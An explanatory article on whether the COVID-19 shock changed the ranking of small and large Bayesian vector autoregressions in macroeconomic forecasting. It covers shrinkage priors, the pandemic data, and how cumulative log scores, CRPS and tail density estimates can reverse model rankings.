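# Did the COVID-19 shock overturn the ranking of small and large economic forecasting models?

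## Small and large forecasting models before 2020, and what the pandemic did to the data

Central banks, finance ministries and commercial forecasters predict output, unemployment, inflation and interest rates with statistical models that extrapolate from the past behaviour of these series. The standard model is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each variable from past values of itself and of every other variable in the model. Some VARs have three variables, many have around twenty, and a few have more than a hundred. Economists have debated the best size since the 1980s, and by 2019 most would have roughly agreed that a model with 15 to 20 variables, estimated with suitable care, forecasts at least as well as one with three, and usually better. In the spring of 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic moved several of the series many times further in a month than they had ever moved before.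 Whether that view still holds depends partly on how strong the evidence for it was, and partly on what kind of event the shock was.

### What an extra variable costs

Write $y_t$ for the list of $n$ variables in month $t$. A VAR with $p$ lags is

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

Here $c$ holds the intercepts, each $A$ is an $n \times n$ table of coefficients, and $u_t$ holds the shocks, the part of this month's values that the past does not predict. The matrix $\Sigma$ gives the typical size of the shocks and the correlations between them. To forecast one month ahead, the economist computes the right-hand side with the shocks set to zero. To forecast further, she feeds the result back in and repeats. Adding the uncertainty about shocks and coefficients turns each single-number forecast into a predictive density, a probability distribution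 for the future value.

With $p$ lags, each equation has an intercept and $p$ coefficients for each of the $n$ variables, or $np + 1$ in all. There are $n$ equations, so the total grows with the square of $n$. Many forecasters use 13 lags with monthly data, which gives a 3-variable model 40 coefficients per equation and 120 in total, and a 15-variable model 196 per equation and 2,940 in total. The shock variances and covariances add 6 parameters to the small model and 120 to the large one. A monthly sample from January 1959 to December 2019 has 732 observations for each variable, which is about 18 per coefficient in each equation of the small model and fewer than four in the large one.

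Economists add variables to small models because leaving out relevant ones distorts the estimates. In *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) describe a well-known example, the "price puzzle", in which small monetary VARs often imply that prices rise after a central bank raises interest rates. The likely reason is that central banks raise rates when they see inflation coming, for instance in commodity prices. A model without commodity prices can't account for that early sign of inflation, so its coefficients link the rate rise to the inflation that follows.

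A model can also have too many coefficients to forecast well. Bańbura and colleagues also estimated a 7-variable model by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that fit the past best. They used 13 lags and ten years of data at a time, so each equation had 92 coefficients to fit to 120 months. The model fitted chance patterns in the sample that did not recur, and the squared errors of its employment forecasts one month ahead averaged 7.56 times those of a naive forecast that employment would keep growing at its average rate.

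### Shrinkage and the Minnesota prior

Bayesian estimation reduces this problem without dropping variables. Before estimation, the economist specifies a prior distribution, which describes the plausible coefficient values, and then combines it with the data. The resulting estimate lies between the prior's central value and the value that fits the data best, and is closer to the prior where the data are uninformative. Econometricians call this pull toward the prior shrinkage, and a VAR estimated this way is a Bayesian VAR, or BVAR. When Bańbura and colleagues applied shrinkage to the same 7 variables and 13 lags, the figure of 7.56 fell to 0.67.

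The usual form is the Minnesota prior, which Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Christopher Sims developed in the 1980s; as Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, explains, the name comes from where they worked at the time. Its starting point is that most economic series resemble a random walk, so that the best guess for next month is this month's value, perhaps with a steady drift. The prior therefore centres the coefficient on a variable's own last value at 1 and every other coefficient at 0. For series that do not persist, such as growth rates, it centres that coefficient at 0 as well. How far a coefficient may stray from its centre depends on its prior variance. For the coefficient on lag $k$ of variable $j$ in the equation for variable $i$, this is

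$$\operatorname{Var}\big[(A_k)_{ij}\big] = \begin{cases} \lambda^2 / k^2 & \text{if } j = i, \\ \vartheta \, (\lambda^2 / k^2)\,(\sigma_i^2 / \sigma_j^2) & \text{if } j \neq i. \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $k^2$ reflects the belief that old values matter less than recent ones. The parameter $\vartheta$, between 0 and 1, keeps the coefficients on other variables closer to zero than those on a variable's own past values, and the ratio of the $\sigma^2$ terms only corrects for units of measurement. The overall tightness, $\lambda$, matters most. At $\lambda = 0$ the data have no influence and the forecast is the random walk. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the estimates approach ordinary least squares. Bańbura and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.108$ for 20 variables. At that value, the prior standard deviation is 0.108 around 1 for the coefficient on a variable's own last value, and 0.009 around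 0 for the coefficient on its value a year ago.

A larger model needs a smaller $\lambda$, meaning stronger shrinkage, because each additional coefficient adds a little estimation noise to the forecast. If the regressors were of similar size and the errors independent, keeping the total noise constant would require $\lambda$ to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of variables. Bańbura and colleagues instead chose $\lambda$ so that every model fit the three variables of interest in the 1960s exactly as well as a 3-variable VAR without shrinkage. This gave 0.262 for 7 variables, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131, a faster decline than the square-root rule implies. Such severe shrinkage still preserves the useful information in the extra variables because macroeconomic series move together. A common signal spread over a hundred related series survives even when the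 coefficient on each is tiny, while the noise peculiar to each series mostly cancels.

Others prefer to estimate the prior's tightness from the data. Chan reports that Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri obtained better forecasts this way in 2015 than with the usual fixed values. However, a few extreme months can then change the prior for the whole model.

### What forecasters believed about size before 2020

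Size labels are inconsistent in this literature. A small model nearly always has 3 variables, but Bańbura and colleagues use "medium" for 20 variables and "large" for 131, while others use "medium" for 7 and "large" for 15. The number of variables is a safer guide than the label.

Shrinkage came into use well before large models did. Litterman found in the 1980s that it improved forecasts even from a six-variable VAR. When he built a 40-variable model for policy analysis, however, he did not rely on the prior alone and limited each equation to about ten variables. Bańbura and colleagues showed that such exclusions were unnecessary if the prior tightened with the size of the model. They used 131 monthly US series to forecast employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate (the central bank's policy rate) over 1971 to 2003. The table gives each model's mean squared forecast error divided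 by that of a random walk with drift, so a ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the random walk.

| Forecast | 3 variables, 13 lags, no shrinkage | 3 variables, fewer lags, no shrinkage | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month ahead | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Consumer prices, 1 month ahead | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
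| Federal funds rate, 1 month ahead | 1.86 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Employment, 12 months ahead | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months ahead | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months ahead | 2.59 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 |

Larger models forecast better, with most of the gain reached by 20 variables, but the first column overstates their advantage. The 3-variable model there has 13 lags and no shrinkage, because its fit was the standard for the other models. In the second column, a statistical criterion that penalises extra coefficients chose the number of lags, and the gap is considerably smaller. For consumer prices one month ahead, going from 3 variables to 131 then lowers the error ratio only from 0.55 to 0.50. At twelve months, the 7-variable model is no better than this leaner 3-variable one. The 20-variable model still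 beats the 3-variable one, clearly for employment and by less for prices.

Squared errors measure the accuracy of only the centre of a forecast. Koop (2011), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, also evaluated the whole predictive density, using the log predictive score, which is higher when a model gave more probability to what then happened. He used 168 quarterly US series ending in 2008 and compared models of 3, 20, 40 and 168 variables under several priors. The models forecast GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate one and four quarters ahead. In 24 comparisons, half by squared errors and half by log scores, the 3-variable models forecast best in nine, and each of the larger sizes did so in five.

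These results support small models less than they first appear to. With the Minnesota prior, moving from 3 to 20 variables improved the forecasts in virtually every case. Small models won most often at the four-quarter horizon, and many of their wins depended on a different prior, under which the data determine which coefficients are set close to zero. Adding variables beyond 20 brought little or no gain, as Bańbura and colleagues had found.

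Koop's more telling result is that the two measures can rank the same models differently. For GDP one quarter ahead, with the prior of Bańbura and colleagues, the 168-variable model had a lower error ratio than the 3-variable model (0.52 against 0.65) but a worse log score (−224 against −206). With 168 variables, $\Sigma$ has 14,196 separate elements, and the uncertainty from estimating them all made the predictive density needlessly wide. The large model therefore gave too little probability to the actual outcomes, even though its point forecasts were more accurate. So even before the pandemic, the ranking of small and large models depended on the measure used.

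Other work asked whether a small model could make up for its missing variables by letting its coefficients change over time. Feldkircher, Huber and Kastner (2017), in *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable*, compared VARs with drifting and constant coefficients at 3, 7 and 15 variables, for the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States. They reasoned that omitting a variable makes the coefficients of a small model appear to move, so drift should matter less once the variable is included. Their one-quarter-ahead results mostly supported this. With 3 variables, the models with drifting coefficients had better log scores, largely because of the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. With 15 variables, the constant-coefficient model became a strong competitor in the euro area and the United Kingdom, but in the United States drifting coefficients still gave clearly better forecasts.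 This exception complicates the comparison with the pandemic evidence on model size, most of which comes from American data.

Larger models also tended to forecast better outside the United States. In *Real-time Forecasting of the Australian Macroeconomy Using Flexible Bayesian VARs*, Zhang and Nguyen (2020) used the data available to forecasters at the time, before later revisions, and found that models with 20 variables tended to forecast GDP growth, inflation and unemployment better than models with 3. They report that the result held when they included the early stage of the pandemic, but this is weak evidence because their data stop at the first quarter of 2020, before the worst of the lockdowns. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) could cite the accuracy of medium-sized models as an established finding when they chose 16 monthly variables for their study of the pandemic, *Addressing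 COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, but none of the evaluation periods behind that finding included a month like April 2020.

### What happened to the series

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) reported in *The Employment Situation* for April 2020 that unemployment had risen from 4.4 percent in March to 14.7 percent. Both the level and the rise of 10.3 points were the largest in a series that begins in 1948. Payroll employment fell from 151.6 million to 131.0 million, or by 13.5 percent. Measured as a change in logarithms, the form forecasters usually use, the fall was 14.6 percent, which matches the "about 15 percent" that Carriero and colleagues quote. They put it at nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly decline. Real income rose by about 12 percent, three times the previous record.

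No VAR estimated on earlier data would have predicted that income would soar while employment collapsed. Average hourly earnings also rose by $1.34 to $30.01 in a single month. The Bureau explained that job losses had fallen heavily on lower-paid workers, which raised the average for those who remained. Most people still in work had not received a raise. A 3-variable model of employment, prices and interest rates has no wage or income series, while the 20-variable model of Bańbura and colleagues includes both, along with consumption, industrial production and housing starts. The number of extreme readings that entered a model thus depended on its size.

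Some of the readings were also unreliable. Interviewers recorded many people as employed but absent when they should have counted them as unemployed on temporary layoff because their workplaces had closed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that classifying them correctly would have raised the unemployment rate, before seasonal adjustment, by almost 5 percentage points.

Prices changed little by comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2020) reported that prices fell 0.8 percent in April 2020, the largest monthly fall since December 2008, mainly because gasoline prices fell 20.6 percent. Excluding food and energy, prices fell 0.4 percent, the largest monthly fall since that series began in 1957. The large change came later. *Consumer Price Index* (2022) reported that prices rose 7.0 percent from December 2020 to December 2021, the largest calendar-year rise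 since 1981.

### Outlier, burst of volatility or lasting break

Economists have read these movements in different ways, and the equation of the VAR shows where the readings differ.

If April 2020 was an outlier, then the shocks $u_t$ in that month came from a far wider distribution than usual, but the coefficients in $c$ and $A$ did not change, and $\Sigma$ soon returned to its old size. Carriero and colleagues allow for this in one of their models by multiplying the standard deviation of a variable's shock by a factor between 2 and 20 in rare months and by 1 in all others. They also found outliers of this kind in the decades before the pandemic.

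A burst of volatility lasts longer. Shocks tend to be similar in size to those just before them, so many forecasters assume stochastic volatility, meaning that the typical size of shocks drifts over time and $\Sigma$ has a different value in every month. In the usual version, the best guess for next month's volatility is this month's. That suits the slow change from the turbulent 1970s to the calm of the later 1980s. But when applied to April 2020, it treats the spike as the new normal and produces extremely wide forecast intervals for months afterwards. Chan, following Carriero and colleagues, recommends a separate component for brief spikes.

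After a structural break, the old equation no longer holds. Its coefficients change permanently, or the shocks become permanently larger. For example, inflation might respond more strongly to a tight labour market than it used to. Models with drifting coefficients suit this case because they allow the relations between variables to change.

How a forecaster should treat the pandemic data depends on which of these readings she accepts. If the extreme months were outliers, she gives them little or no weight in estimation and trusts the old coefficients. If they were a burst of volatility, she does much the same but also widens her forecast intervals until the turbulence subsides. If they marked a break, she can no longer trust the old data, and discarding the pandemic months may discard the first evidence of the new relations. A break would also matter more directly for the choice of model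 size. In principle, a 15-variable model has 2,940 coefficients to re-estimate from the months since the break, while a 3-variable model has 120. Shrinkage pulls both toward the random walk, whatever the new values are.

The April release suggested that the shock to the labour market would be short-lived. Of the 23.1 million unemployed, 18.1 million reported that they were on temporary layoff, and the number of permanent job losers had risen by only 544,000. Carriero and colleagues treat the coefficients as constant throughout, a common assumption in forecasting that, by their account, has been successful so far. They also cite work by Serena Ng, who used pandemic indicators to remove the influence of COVID-19 from the data and found that the economy's responses to other shocks looked similar before and after the pandemic. This is evidence against a break in the coefficients, but it is weaker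 than it seems. Her method attributes to the pandemic anything that moved with the indicators, so it could also remove a change in behaviour that coincided with the pandemic.

Outliers are even harder to tell from bursts of volatility while events are under way, because the two look identical after one extreme month and can be told apart only with data from the following months. Even with hindsight the difference is a matter of degree, since a spike that takes half a year to fade has features of both. Carriero and colleagues considered letting outliers persist from month to month but decided against it, because persistent outliers are difficult to distinguish from ordinary movements in volatility in samples of the usual length.

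Inflation in 2021 fits the outlier reading badly. In its *Consumer Price Index* release for December 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a monthly rise of 0.5 percent, after 0.8 percent in November. Neither figure is extreme, and November's rise was no larger than the fall in prices in April 2020. The run of such rises was unusual. It could have come from a series of upward shocks while the relations between economic variables stayed the same, or from a change in those relations. A rule that drops months according to the size of their movements would remove April 2020 from the employment data but probably keep every month of the inflation that followed.

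## Score two models on equal terms with cumulative log predictive scores

An average score for 2020 and 2021 can be the same for a model that failed badly in April 2020 and one that did slightly worse in every month of the inflation that followed. Economists therefore score both models at every date and keep a running sum of the difference. Most of the care goes into making sure the models differ only in size.

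### From target variables to a running sum

The economist first chooses target variables that both models contain. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (Huber and Marcellino, 2023) compares models of 3, 6 and 15 variables and scores all of them on unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, the three variables in the smallest model. *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic* (Sznajderska and Haug, 2023) extends a 3-variable model of industrial production, consumer prices and an interest rate to 20 variables. The large model's extra variables then raise its score only if they improve its forecasts of the targets.

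Both models must measure the targets in the same units. Writing inflation in percent instead of as a fraction multiplies every value by 100, which divides the density by 100 and lowers the log score by 4.6 in every month. The 4.6 cancels if both models use percent, but it outweighs any real difference between them if only one does. The economist also needs to choose lags and a prior that suit each model's size, using only data from before the first forecast. Poor choices for the small model make the large one look better than it is, as the comparison by Bańbura and colleagues showed.

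Next she splits the data into a training sample and an evaluation sample. Huber and Marcellino first estimated their models on January 1974 to June 2001 and forecast 1, 3 and 12 months ahead. They then added one month of data, estimated and forecast again, and repeated this up to July 2021. This is an expanding sample. A rolling sample instead has a fixed length and drops its oldest observation each time it adds a new one. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, used rolling samples of 1,250 trading days, about five years, to forecast 7,324 daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. A rolling sample adapts faster if the economy changes, and an extreme month eventually drops out of it. But it can leave a large model with too little data. With 15 variables and 13 lags, each equation has 195 lag coefficients, while ten years of data contain only 120 months.

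At each date the economist computes the predictive density from data up to the previous date, waits for the outcome (or looks it up) and records the logarithm of the density at that value. Write $y_t$ for the outcome of the target variables in month $t$, $Y_{t-1}$ for all the data up to the month before, and $M$ for the model. The log predictive score for the month is

$$S_t(M) = \ln p(y_t \mid Y_{t-1}, M).$$

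With $t_0$ as the last date of the training sample, the cumulative score difference at date $T$ is

$$D_T = \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \big[\, S_t(M_{\text{large}}) - S_t(M_{\text{small}}) \,\big].$$

A positive $D_T$ means that the large model has the better record so far. A difference of 1 in a single month means that the large model's density at the outcome was $e$ (about 2.72) times as high as the small model's. Many studies report the monthly average instead of the sum, which ranks the models the same way but doesn't show when one gained on the other.

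As Geweke and Amisano point out in their 2009 paper, the formula works for any density that is a complete probability distribution and uses only information available at the time. The density could even come from someone's unaided judgement.

### The running sum as a Bayes factor

Under certain conditions $D_T$ also has an exact meaning in probability theory. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, compared five models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005 by their predictive likelihoods, the probability densities that the models had given to the returns that then occurred. The argument rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of two events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and for a whole series of outcomes this becomes

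$$p(y_{t_0+1}, \dots, y_T \mid Y_{t_0}, M) = \prod_{t=t_0+1}^{T} p(y_t \mid Y_{t-1}, M).$$

On the left is the density that the model gave, at the end of the training sample, to the entire path that followed. Each factor on the right is a one-step-ahead density, computed after the model has absorbed all the earlier outcomes. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of log scores. Subtracting the small model's sum from the large model's gives

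$$D_T = \ln \frac{p(y_{t_0+1}, \dots, y_T \mid Y_{t_0}, M_{\text{large}})}{p(y_{t_0+1}, \dots, y_T \mid Y_{t_0}, M_{\text{small}})}.$$

The ratio is the predictive Bayes factor. Multiplying it by the odds between the two models at the end of the training sample gives the odds after the evaluation sample, as Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*. Before the decomposition was used to compare forecasts, Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, used it to compute such odds efficiently.

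The identity requires one-step-ahead scores and an expanding sample, because the chain rule conditions each forecast on all earlier data. A rolling sample drops old observations, so its summed scores still measure forecasting performance but no longer give a Bayes factor. The scores must also cover every variable in both models, which is impossible when the models differ in size. The 15-variable model forecasts the three targets from the past of all 15 series, and the product of those forecast probabilities is not the probability it assigns to the path of the three targets alone. The identity holds exactly for two priors on the same 15 variables. For 3 variables against 15, the odds only help interpret the size of $D_T$.

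Even exact odds only compare the models included. Geweke and Amisano stress in *Optimal Prediction Pools* that, as data accumulate, the probability of one model tends to one even when all the models are false. They found that weighted averages of several models' densities scored substantially better than the best single model, and some of the weight went to models that looked clearly inferior on their own. An equal mix of two densities never scores more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69, below the better of the two in any month. The cumulative difference also doesn't show whether either model is any good. Their 2010 paper checked this with the probability integral transform, the share of the predictive distribution that lies below the outcome. Over many dates, a good model's shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

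### An invented example, and how to read the plot

Suppose that two models forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead with normal densities. The log score of a normal density is

$$S = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \ln\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the model predicted and $z$ is the standardised error, the forecast error divided by $\sigma$. The term $-\ln\sigma$ rewards a narrow density, and $-z^2/2$ penalises a miss relative to that width. Let the large model predict $\sigma = 0.16$ percentage points and the small one $\sigma = 0.20$, and let both be well calibrated in calm months, meaning that their errors are on average as large as they predicted. The average of $z^2$ is then 1 for both, the last terms cancel, and the large model gains $\ln(0.20/0.16) = 0.22$ a month on average. Over 100 months it builds up a lead of 22.3.

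Then both models miss by 2.0 points in one month. For the large model $z = 2.0/0.16 = 12.5$, and for the small one $z = 2.0/0.20 = 10$. The penalties $z^2/2$ are 78.1 and 50.0. The large model's narrower density offsets 0.22 of the difference, so its log score for the month is 27.9 lower than the small model's. The cumulative difference falls from 22.3 to −5.6 and the ranking reverses.

The small model's central forecast for that month was wrong by the same 2.0 points as the large model's. The small model scored higher because it had been less precise over the previous 100 months, so its density was wider when the miss came. When both models miss by the same amount, the small one scores higher if the miss exceeds 0.18, and the gap grows with the square of the miss. The large model scores 6.8 lower than the small one after a miss of 1.0, and 112 lower after a miss of 4.0. In terms of odds,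 the 100 calm months turn an even bet into one of about 4.9 billion to one for the large model, and the single bad month then turns that into 267 to one against it. Cumulative scores need careful reading because one observation can change them this much.

The plot of $D_T$ against time starts at zero, climbs unevenly for 100 months, drops almost vertically and then climbs again. Its slope shows which model is currently forecasting better, its level shows the sum so far, and a vertical jump comes from a single date. In the months after the drop, the curve is below zero but rising, so the large model is forecasting better again but still has the worse total score. At a gain of 0.22 a month, it needs another 25 calm months to regain the lead.

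The change in the curve between two dates is the score for the months in between, whatever happened earlier. Starting the evaluation later shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape. The rise up to December 2019 shows how the models compared before 2020, and the part after the fall shows how they compared during the recovery.

The shape of the cumulative score difference is also evidence of whether the pandemic was an outlier or a break, meaning a lasting change in the relations between variables. An outlier should cause a jump, after which the old slope returns. A break that hurt one model more than the other would change the slope, which would not return to its old value. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a break that hurt both models equally wouldn't affect the difference.

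Slopes over short periods are not very reliable. If the two models' errors were independent, the monthly difference in the example would have a standard deviation of about 1, several times its average of 0.22, and the better model would score lower in many years by chance. The errors of models that forecast the same series usually move together, which reduces the noise, but formal tests are still needed to judge how much of a slope is due to chance.

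A large jump also makes the rest of the plot look nearly flat, so Huber and Marcellino drew the months from January 2020 in a separate panel with its own scale.

### The same miss under other densities and other scoring rules

The collapse in the example depends on the normal density, whose tails thin out extremely fast. A Student-t density has fatter tails, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. With 5 degrees of freedom and scale $s$, its log score is a constant minus $\ln s$ minus $3\ln(1 + z^2/5)$, where $z$ is now the miss divided by $s$. (The standard deviation of this density is 1.29 times $s$.) With the same scales of 0.16 and 0.20 and the same miss of 2.0, the last term subtracts 10.4 from the large model's score and 9.1 from the small model's. The month then reduces the large model's lead by 1.1, compared with 27.9 under the normal density, and leaves it about 21.3 ahead.

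With these densities, the large model's log score can fall behind the small model's by at most 1.12 in one month, however large the miss. Each model's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the miss, and the difference between the two penalties approaches a constant for very large misses. So the ranking after an extreme month can depend more on the tail shape the economist assumed than on the number of variables in the model.

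A standard BVAR is much closer to the normal case. Uncertainty about the shock variance turns its density into a Student-t, but with roughly as many degrees of freedom as the sample has months. With 700 degrees of freedom, the large model would still lose about 23.6 in the extreme month, just enough to reverse the ranking.

The example also holds the two widths fixed, as a model with constant shock variance nearly does. A model that had predicted $\sigma = 2.0$ for the extreme month would have scored −2.1, against −77.2 for the large model and −49.3 for the small one. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (Huber, Koop and colleagues, 2020) found a gain of this kind in estimates of current-quarter GDP growth for Germany, Spain, France and Italy. Its model replaces the straight-line relations of a VAR with many small decision trees. The model beat a linear VAR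 by much more once the first half of 2020 was included, mainly because its predictive variance widened in time. In *Subspace shrinkage in conjugate Bayesian vector autoregressions* (Huber and Koop, 2023), by contrast, strong priors produced narrow densities, which helped in tranquil periods but gave the outcomes of 2020 almost no probability.

Other scoring rules respond to the same miss less steeply. Squared error ignores the predicted width altogether. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole density but measures distance instead of probability. In the form where lower is better, it is

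$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the predictive density. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread, so that an honest, wide density does not lose out to a falsely confident one.

For a normal density and a very large miss, the CRPS is almost exactly the size of the miss minus $0.56\sigma$. It averages $0.56\sigma$ for a calibrated model in calm months. The large model therefore gains 0.023 in an average calm month and loses the same amount in the extreme month. The table shows the large model's lead under each rule, with positive numbers in its favour.

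| Scoring rule | After 100 calm months | Change in the extreme month | Lead after 101 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, normal densities | 22.31 | −27.90 | −5.59 |
| Log score, Student-t densities (5 degrees of freedom) | 22.31 | −1.06 | 21.25 |
| CRPS, normal densities | 2.257 | −0.023 | 2.234 |
| Squared error | 1.44 | 0.00 | 1.44 |

The rows are in different units, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are meaningful. Squared error is also sensitive to large misses, because it grows with the square of the miss. It shows no change here only because both models missed by the same amount. If the large model had missed by 2.34 instead of 2.0, squared error would also have ranked it behind the small model, whereas the CRPS would have done so only for a miss above 4.2.

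Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, state that as an outcome moves away from a normal density, the log-score penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS penalty grows only in proportion to it. With a Laplace density, which has fatter tails, both penalties grow in proportion to the distance, so the CRPS penalty no longer grows more slowly. They call a rule robust only if its penalty stops growing, so neither score is robust by their definition.

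They also built a small example, with two models and two variables, in which one miss decides the ranking. The first model's density for variable one is centred on the outcome and ten times as narrow as the second model's. Both models miss badly on variable two, the first by 4.5 and the second by 4.4, and the second model is slightly less confident there. The second model wins with an average log score of −6.38 against −6.42, although it is much worse on variable one and only slightly better on variable two. The CRPS also picks the second model, because it measures errors in hundredths for variable one and in whole units for variable two.

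This dependence on scale is the main argument against replacing the log score with the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series whose volatility rises and falls over time, and counted how often each rule ranked the true model above one with the wrong variance. The log score did considerably better than the CRPS, which gives most weight to the volatile stretches. So on data that include 2020, the CRPS avoids the explosive penalty but still gives the turbulent months more weight than the calm ones. Bolin and Wallin's remedy, a scaled CRPS that divides the miss by the expected spread, performed almost identically to the log score in that simulation. In the invented example, the scaled CRPS leaves the large model ahead, with a lead of about 11.2 that the extreme month reduces by 2.1.

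The log score can also be defended on principle. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting the probabilities she believes, and local if it depends only on the density she assigned to what happened. Geweke and Amisano recall in *Optimal Prediction Pools* that, apart from rescaling, the log score is the only rule with both properties. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, regard the choice between a local rule and one that rewards near misses, such as the CRPS, as ultimately subjective. An economist comparing models of different sizes should therefore compute both the log score and the CRPS. If the log score with normal tails reverses a ranking and the CRPS does not, the reversal probably came from the width of the densities in a few months, and she should look for those months before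 concluding anything about the number of variables.

### Evaluating a density far in its tail

The log score needs the height of the density at the outcome, and a Bayesian model usually delivers simulated draws instead of a formula. With draws of the coefficients and shock variances in hand, the economist can estimate the density in two ways. She can compute the exact normal density at the outcome for each draw and average these densities:

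$$\hat p(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid Y_{t-1}, \theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th draw of the parameters. Or she can simulate one future value from each draw and fit a smooth curve, known as a kernel density estimate, to the simulated values.

The two methods agree in the middle of the distribution, but the smooth curve fails in the tail. In the example, the small model has $\sigma = 0.20$ and the outcome lies 2.0 from the centre. The most extreme of 10,000 simulated values will typically lie only about 0.77 from the centre, so the fitted height at the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast the curve falls beyond the most extreme draw. With the usual choice of smoothing, the estimated log score is about −680, whereas the true one is −49.3. For the large model the estimate is about −1,330. The large model's shortfall relative to the small one therefore grows from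 28 to about 650, purely because of error in the computation.

Krüger and colleagues measured the problem in simulations where they knew the true density, a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom. Under the log score, averaging the exact densities over only 50 draws was more accurate than a kernel estimate from 20,000. They also examined a common shortcut, fitting a normal curve to the mean and variance of the simulated values. However many draws the economist takes, this curve does not converge to the right density unless that density is normal. Under the log score, the shortcut ranks models only by their means and variances. That is sometimes good enough, but it ignores the fat tails that matter most in an extreme month.

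Averaging exact densities can also be unreliable when the outcome lies far in the tail of the forecast. The few draws with the largest variances then supply nearly all of the average, and a second run with new random numbers can give a noticeably different score. The economist should repeat the calculation for the extreme dates and report how much the score changes. Computers also round any number below about $e^{-745}$ to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. A normal density becomes that small about 39 standard deviations from the mean. To avoid this, the economist can store each density as a logarithm, subtract the largest logarithm from all of them before exponentiating and averaging, and add it back to the logarithm of the average.

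### One variable or several, one month ahead or twelve

A joint score evaluates the predicted density of all the targets at once, including the predicted correlations between them, while a marginal (single-variable) score evaluates one target at a time. *Minnesota BART* (2025), which combines the Minnesota prior with a forecasting method built from decision trees, trained its models on 160 observations and plotted separate cumulative scores for GDP and the federal funds rate over the remaining 56. Its preferred prior did less well on point forecasts of GDP but best on the density, a difference that a single summary of accuracy would not have shown.

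The joint score equals the sum of the single-variable scores only if the model treats the targets as independent. Suppose two series usually move together, with a predicted correlation of 0.5, and each misses by two standard deviations. If both miss in the same direction, they lower the joint log score by 2.5, compared with 4.0 when the separate penalties are added. If they miss in opposite directions, they lower it by 7.9. The second case occurred in April 2020, when income soared while employment collapsed. Only the joint score captures this kind of failure, but the single-variable scores show which target produced a jump. Some economists also score a combination that matters in practice. For example, *A flexible observed factor model with separate dynamics for the factor volatilities* (2011) scored forecasts of a set of asset returns jointly and also scored forecasts of the return on an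 equally weighted portfolio of them.

For longer horizons, the economist simulates many paths of future values up to the month before the target date, evaluates the density for the last step on each path, and averages the results. The sum of the resulting scores is a valid measure of, say, 12-month-ahead forecasting, but it no longer corresponds to the Bayes factor. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) treats the Bayes factor as the one-step-ahead case of a more general comparison. Pajor and colleagues show that the average score at longer horizons has no direct Bayesian interpretation, and they propose a measure that separates forecasting ability at a given horizon from what the models learn as data arrive. In their simulations, a less adequate model could forecast better several steps ahead than the model that had generated the data. Their comparisons on American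 unemployment, inflation and interest rates also changed with the horizon. One model can therefore forecast better than another at one month and worse at twelve.

At long horizons, the cumulative score also counts the same surprise repeatedly. Every 12-month-ahead forecast of unemployment made from April 2019 to March 2020 missed the jump of April 2020, and unemployment was still above its old level in March 2021, when the last of those forecasts fell due. The sum therefore includes twelve bad scores in a row from one event, and they are far from independent evidence. The economist should plot each score at the date of the outcome, because plotting it at the forecast origin would make the bad scores begin in April 2019, a year before the shock.

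### Which release counts as the outcome

Statistical agencies revise many series after first publishing them, so today's data are not the data that forecasters had. Most comparisons of model size use current data for both estimation and the outcome, which measures how well the models would have forecast with information nobody had at the time. Real-time studies such as Zhang and Nguyen's avoid this, but researchers must still choose whether to score forecasts against the first release or the latest revision, since the two can differ.

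The choice of data vintage can favour one model. A large model uses more series, so if revisions make those series more accurate, using current data may improve its forecasts more than those of a 3-variable model. Revisions to the outcome also change the score of a narrow density more than that of a wide one. In the invented example, if the first release implies a miss of 0.3 for both models and a revision raises it to 0.4, the large model's score falls by 0.49 more than the small model's. That is more than the large model gains on the small one in two average calm months.

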